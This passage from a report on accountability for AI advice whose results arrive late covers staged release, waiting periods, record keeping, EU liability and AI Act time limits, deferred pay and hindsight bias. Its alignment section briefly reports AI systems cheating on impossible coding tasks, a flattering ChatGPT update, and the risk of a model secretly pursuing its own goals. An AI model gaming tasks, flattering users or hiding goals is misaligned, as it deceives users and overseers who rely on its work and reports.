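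The rule uses 31 because, with 2,200 patients in each group and no real difference, a gap that large in either direction would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. If the adviser raises the failure rate to 7%, the average gap is 44, and the first stage has about a 20% chance of missing the harm, which is another reason for the second stage.

### When even a small release is too dangerous

Staged release works because a bad adviser does less harm when it treats fewer patients. Staged release fails when a single trial could cause a catastrophe. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, an essay by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify". Its main example is alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend.

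The essay describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. A new drug can be tested safely in a petri dish, but the results may not predict what happens in patients, and testing it directly on patients can kill them. A developer training an AI to make money could move from safe to direct feedback in steps, starting the AI on a virtual trading account, then giving it a real one, and finally having it try to raise the value of a whole company. Each step is more direct and riskier than the last, but even the final one could give an irresponsible company several results to learn from.

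Alignment research may have no such steps. Nobody can release a misaligned superintelligent AI, observe the catastrophe and then correct the AI. A developer could instead reward research that human evaluators approve of, but this might produce work that only looks good. The essay argues that AI may automate capabilities research (work that makes AI more able) faster than alignment research, because benchmark scores and profits are safer to measure.

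Readers' replies to the essay disagree about how serious the problem is. One argues that AI progress has been rapid but continuous, with smaller gaps between releases, which would make lessons from one model more likely to hold for the next. Another says that people also find alignment research hard without a measurable goal. A third says that even if an expert could verify a solution, governments and company leaders might have to take the expert's word for it, as US Army officers did when physicists calculated that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

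In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about a plan in which each generation of AI helps researchers assess the safety of the next. Before using the next system, the researchers combine their evidence into one estimate of the chance that it isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the AI systems doing the research is trying to deceive anyone.

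One reason is that the evidence may share a flaw. Suppose five tests would each miss a dangerous AI 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001$$

or one in 100,000. If all five rely on the same mistaken assumption, the chance could be as high as one in ten. AI researchers may make this worse, because copies of one model share training data and tend to make the same mistakes. Training on human approval also favours the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

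In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this process because an overconfident assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous AI before anyone finds the error. They see two possible solutions, though neither is reliable yet. One is to train AI on tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over. The other is to break hard judgements into parts that people can check.

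The argument is strongest for systems that could cause a catastrophe the first time they fail. Many alignment failures today are much less dangerous, and developers can learn from them. For example, OpenAI found that its ChatGPT update was too flattering and withdrew it within days. So the disagreement is largely about whether lessons from weaker systems will apply to much stronger ones. Bowkis and colleagues report that current AI systems often cheat on impossible coding tasks, but researchers caught these errors, so we can't infer from them how many others go unnoticed.

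### A waiting period for new AI models

In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities before using it for research on making future AI models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow over time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for legal speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human involvement, and suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days.

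Critics think 14 days is too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that keeping the wait in place throughout would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four, but still welcomes the experiment as practice for longer waits. Both papers rely on modelling by the AI Futures Project, so their estimates don't independently confirm each other.

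A waiting period also gives developers time to test the model before it affects its successors. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes at least 10 days of testing before any wider internal use, possibly rising to 90, because some problems with more capable models take longer to appear, such as those in large groups of AI agents and in long-running tasks. If a type of fault appears at a constant rate and half of all cases show up within 180 days, a 14-day test would reveal about 5% of them and a 90-day test about 29%.

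## Holding advisers responsible when results come years later

Staged releases and waiting periods reduce harm that appears late, but some bad advice will still get through. Suppose a treatment fails eight years after an AI adviser recommended it. Holding anyone responsible would then require a record of the recommendation and the information the adviser had, a company or person that still exists and can pay, a law that still allows a claim, and a judge who can tell a bad decision from bad luck. If each has an independent 80% chance of being available when the result arrives, the chance that all four will be is only 41%.

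### What to record with each piece of advice

Nobody can reconstruct an AI system's advice reliably years later, because the company may have retired the model and the web pages it read may have changed. Whoever uses the advice should therefore store the following on the day:

1. The exact version of the model, with its instructions and the tools it could use.
2. Everything the model received, as copies rather than links.
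3. The full answer, including the probability it gave and the alternatives it rejected.
4. The date, and the event, source and deadline that will settle whether the answer was right.
5. What the person did with the advice, and who made the final decision.
6. Who will look up the outcome, and when.

A version name is of limited use if nobody can run that version again. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic would then be able to rerun an old model on a disputed case, but an outside investigator would need the company's cooperation.

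The record also has to be hard to alter. The hospitals in the earlier example could deposit a hash of each day's records with an outside body. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. Storage is cheap. At one megabyte per patient and 1,000 patients a day, 25 years of records take up about nine terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Privacy is a bigger obstacle, because European data protection law generally forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires.

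### How long the EU AI Act requires records to last

The EU AI Act requires much less than the list above. Its main record-keeping rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those in many medical devices and those that screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 12* page states that these systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. It specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, so developers of other high-risk systems have more choice over what to log.

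The Act requires developers and users to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to its text in ETO AGORA, a library of AI laws. Six months is about 182 days, and the hospitals' scans come 180 days after treatment. A hospital that kept logs for only the minimum could delete them within days of learning that a bone hadn't healed. For a cancer drug judged by five-year survival, the logs could be deleted four and a half years before the outcome is known. The Act gives no figure above six months, though a regulator could argue that a suitable period means years in such cases.

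Developers must keep technical documentation longer, for ten years after the system's release, so a patient who gets advice in year nine has only one more year of guaranteed documentation. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* also requires each country to decide how the documents stay available if the developer goes bankrupt or closes.

None of these duties applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex exempts systems on the market by then unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. If an adviser is released in 2027,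 a private hospital could therefore use it for many years with no duty under the Act to keep its logs.

Digital Policy Alert lists the duties to monitor high-risk systems after release and report serious incidents as in force since August 2026. But the exemption for existing systems, as worded, seems to cover these duties too. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had separate duties since August 2025. Companies that sign the code of practice for these models agree to keep old versions of their documentation for ten years after release, according to ETO AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*. This documentation describes the model but doesn't include its answers to particular people.

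The amendment also gives the EU's AI Office a five-year limit for imposing fines over the systems it supervises. The five years start on the day a company breaks the rules, or on the day a continuing breach ends. A breach that causes its first visible harm in year six could therefore go unpunished.

### Companies that have closed or cannot pay

Even perfect records don't help an injured person if the company has closed. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, roughly two-thirds of new business establishments in the United States close within ten years.

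Limited assets also weaken a company's reason to be careful. Suppose a company with $10 million has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm through bad advice, and could remove the risk by spending $1 million on testing. The expected harm is $10 million, so for society the testing is well worth the cost. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $100,000. If the harm would appear in 20 years and the company discounts the future at 8% a year, that loss is worth about $21,000 today.

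Compulsory insurance can help if it covers late claims. Many professional policies cover only claims made while the policy is running, so an adviser that closes has to buy extra cover for the years afterwards. Other policies cover harm done during the policy period, whenever the claim is made. French building law requires builders to insure their ten-year liability, and it requires whoever commissions the building to buy a second policy that pays for serious repairs before anyone has settled who was to blame.

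Insurers also have to wait for the results of AI advice. An insurer that has seen few outcomes has little basis for setting a premium, so it may overcharge careful companies or refuse to cover the risks that take longest to resolve.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Inside Privacy lists the inclusion of AI and other software among the directive's main changes.

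Under the directive, a claim normally expires ten years after the manufacturer put the product on the market. The limit is 25 years if the injury appeared too slowly for the person to sue in that time. Linklaters' *The Product Liability Directive* lists this longer period among the changes from the old rules. Within these limits, people have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and who was responsible.

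The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so someone who lost a pension by following an AI adviser would need to sue under another law, such as contract law. The directive also doesn't count information itself as a product. An AI adviser is software and therefore a product, but lawyers could dispute whether a wrong answer is a defect in the software or wrong information.

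A further obstacle is the "development risk" defence. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available, both at release and for as long as it controlled the product, for example through updates. Supporters argue that companies can't insure against dangers nobody could know about, and would hold back useful products without the defence. Critics object that it leaves the injured person to bear the loss. The defence matters most where feedback is slow, because more products will have been released before anyone could have found the defect. Countries may treat the defence differently. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products.

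The directive also makes it easier to prove a case about complex technology. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and present it in an understandable form. They can presume a defect if the company refuses, or if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and the new rules cover products released after 8 December. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, according to the October press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Reed Smith reports that the German bill removed an €85 million cap on liability for personal injury. If a country misses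 the deadline, injured people generally can't sue a company under the directive itself and must rely on older national law, which may not clearly cover software.

### A claim that outlives its evidence

Suppose a developer releases the hospitals' adviser on 1 March 2029, after the AI Act's duties have begun. Seven years later it recommends an operation that slowly damages a patient's joint:

| Date | Event |
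|---|---|
| 1 March 2029 | The developer releases the adviser |
| 1 June 2036 | The adviser recommends the operation |
| 1 December 2036 | The hospital may delete its log |
| 1 March 2039 | Most claims expire, and the developer may destroy its technical documentation |
| 1 June 2041 | The patient notices the damage and learns its cause |
| 1 June 2044 | The patient's three years to sue run out |
| 1 March 2054 | The 25-year limit ends all remaining claims |

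The patient notices the damage more than two years after the ten-year limit, but can still sue because the injury was slow to appear. By then the log may have been gone for four and a half years and the documentation for two years. A court can presume a defect when a company withholds evidence, but it might not if the company destroyed it lawfully.

Other people harmed by software of the same age would have no claim under the directive. If a similar program had approved the concrete for a family's house and the walls cracked in 2041, the family would be too late, because the longer limit covers only personal injury. A patient injured immediately by the adviser in April 2039 would already be too late that day, because the ten years run from the product's release, not from the advice.

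A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, so a developer that rebuilds its adviser every year may remain liable for much longer. Courts will have to decide which updates count as substantial modifications.

### Time limits on building claims

Legislatures have had much longer to set time limits for buildings, and they have reached very different answers:

| Claim | Outer limit |
|---|---|
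| Germany, defects in a building | 5 years from acceptance of the work |
| France, serious defects | 10 years from acceptance |
| California, hidden defects | 10 years from completion |
| England, negligence with hidden damage | 15 years from the negligent act |
| England, unfit homes completed since 28 June 2022 | 15 years from completion |
| England, unfit homes completed before that date | 30 years from completion |

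These are the usual limits, and most have exceptions, such as for fraud. Staff at the Seabrook nuclear plant found the cracked concrete 19 years after the plant opened. For an ordinary building with the same history, it would be too late to bring any claim in the table except the last.

The 30-year limit dates from 2022. After the Grenfell Tower fire in London killed 72 people in 2017, inspectors found dangerous cladding on many other buildings, often too late for the owners to sue. Parliament responded by extending the limit for existing homes from six years to 30. A legislature can revive expired claims this way, but by then the builder may have gone out of business and documents may have been thrown away.

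Short time limits on lawsuits have a real justification, since witnesses forget, records disappear, and builders who can be sued indefinitely have to keep paying for insurance. But lost records are a weaker reason to bar claims about AI advice, because computers can store whole conversations cheaply. A longer limit would also give developers a reason to keep their records, if the law allowed courts to draw conclusions from missing ones.

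### Voters who reward relief but not prevention

Legal liability punishes harm, but people also need a reason to do useful work whose benefits appear late. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending in American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

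The $15 figure may be too high for typical projects. The National Institute of Building Sciences estimated in 2019 that federal grants for disaster mitigation save about $6 for every dollar spent. The two figures cover different programmes and come from different methods, but prevention would be a good investment at either rate.

Researchers also disagree about whether voters are short-sighted. In *Preventing Prevention* (2019), Sean Gailmard and John Patty present a model in which fully rational voters still get too little prevention. Voters can see that a flooded town needs help, but they find it harder to tell whether a new flood barrier is necessary or mainly benefits the politician's friends. If the model is right, telling voters to think further ahead would do less good than giving them independent evidence that the barrier is needed.

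An AI adviser has a similar problem when it recommends a costly precaution. If the precaution works, nothing happens, and the client may conclude that the money was wasted. If the adviser wrote down its forecast of the risk with and without the precaution, the client could at least check that forecast against comparable cases.

### Deferring bankers' pay

Another approach is to hold back part of the adviser's payment until more of the results are known. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators applied this to bankers, who had earned bonuses on loans that later failed. UK banks must defer at least 40% of the bonuses of well-paid staff whose decisions could endanger the bank. For the part of a bonus above £660,000, the minimum is 60%. The bank can cancel deferred pay if problems emerge, and in serious cases it can reclaim a bonus already paid.

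In October 2025 the UK regulators cut the minimum deferral period for senior bank managers' bonuses from seven years to four, and allowed the first instalment after one year instead of three. They wanted to make London more competitive while keeping pay tied to long-term results. Suppose half of the problems in a bank's loans appear within eight years, with the same share of the remaining problems appearing each year. About 45% would appear before the last instalment under the seven-year minimum, but only 29% under the four-year one.

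Some evidence suggests that pay rules reduce risk. In *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (2021), Anya Kleymenova and İrem Tuna found that UK banks contributed less to risk in the financial system after the country introduced its pay code. More of the banks' chief executives also left. The code changed several features of pay at once, and regulators were tightening other banking rules in the same years, so the study can't isolate the effect of deferring pay.

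Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp, in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022), model how a bank chooses to pay a manager under such rules. In their model, moderate deferral requirements can improve risk management, depending partly on how quickly information about the manager's work arrives. Very strict requirements worsen it, because they make careful work so expensive to reward that the bank accepts less of it.

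A company that sells AI advice could accept similar terms by placing part of its fee in escrow until the outcome is due. This would work best for delays of a few years, because few companies would change what they do for money they would receive in thirty years.

### Judging a decision after learning the result

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read about a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and gave probabilities for four possible results. People who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Those who were told that the British had won, and were asked to answer as if they didn't know, gave it 57%. People told that one of the other three results had occurred also gave that result a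 higher probability than people who were told nothing.

Later research supports the effect. A 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues found a small to moderate average effect. In 2021, Gilad Feldman and colleagues reproduced Fischhoff's main finding with new participants.

Hindsight bias matters in court because negligence often depends on how likely the harm looked beforehand. Suppose a precaution costs $3,000 and would have prevented a $20,000 loss. If the chance of the loss was 10%, the expected loss was $2,000, and skipping the precaution was reasonable. If hindsight makes a judge think the chance was 20%, the expected loss seems to be $4,000, and the same decision looks negligent.

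Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested whether knowing the outcome changes how people judge a decision in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked people about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. Only 24% of those who judged before any flood thought the city should pay, while 57% of those who learned that a flood had occurred thought the city had been negligent not to. Warning people about hindsight bias made no significant difference.

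A second error, outcome bias, affects judgements of the decision itself. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey told participants about medical decisions and gambles, including everything the decision-maker had known. In one case, a surgeon performed a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Participants rated the decision better when the patient survived than when the patient died, although the odds were the same. A 2023 replication with 692 people found a larger effect than the original. It appeared even among participants who said outcomes shouldn't count.

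Results carry some information about the decision when the judge can't see everything the decision-maker knew, but people give a single result too much weight.

### How many cases a fair verdict needs

Suppose an adviser gives an operation a 10% chance of failure, and it fails. Before the operation, a judge thinks there is a 90% chance that the adviser is sound, so that such operations really do fail 10% of the time. Otherwise the adviser is unsound and they fail 30% of the time. After the failure, the chance that the adviser is unsound is

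$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 25\%$$

The failure has raised the chance that the adviser is unsound from 10% to 25%, but the adviser is still three times as likely to be sound. A second independent failure in a row would raise the chance to 50%.

A reliable verdict needs many more cases. The table shows how many forecasts of 10% a judge could examine, and how many failures would justify a verdict against the adviser:

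| Real failure rate of an unsound adviser | Cases | Failures needed | Sound advisers condemned | Unsound advisers cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25 | 6 | 3% | 19% |
| 20% | 100 | 16 | 4% | 13% |
| 12% | 1,500 | 170 | 5% | 20% |

A judge can also combine forecasts with different probabilities. If an adviser gives probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ for independent failures, the expected number of failures is $\sum p_i$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{\sum p_i(1-p_i)}$. With 50 forecasts of 10% and 50 of 30%, an adviser whose probabilities are accurate should see about 20 failures, give or take 4. Thirty or more would occur by luck less than 1% of the time. Failures that share a cause, such as loan defaults in a recession, are weaker evidence. If the company keeps replacing its model, the judge may have to combine forecasts from several versions, and the result then reflects on the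 company more than on any one model.

Courts seldom see a fair sample, because people sue only when something goes wrong. If 1,000 patients have operations with a 10% risk of failure and the 100 whose operations fail all sue, every case in court is a failure. To judge the adviser, the court also needs the records of the other 900 patients. The same problem arises under the Product Liability Directive, even though claimants don't have to prove fault. A 10% failure rate isn't in itself a defect in an adviser that correctly warned of a 10% risk, so proving a defect may require many cases.

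A single case is sometimes enough to establish that an adviser made a mistake. If the record shows that a scan revealed an infection and the adviser recommended the operation without mentioning it, an expert can identify the mistake whether or not the patient recovered. To avoid outcome bias, the court could remove the outcomes from the records and give experts a mixture of successful and failed cases to assess.
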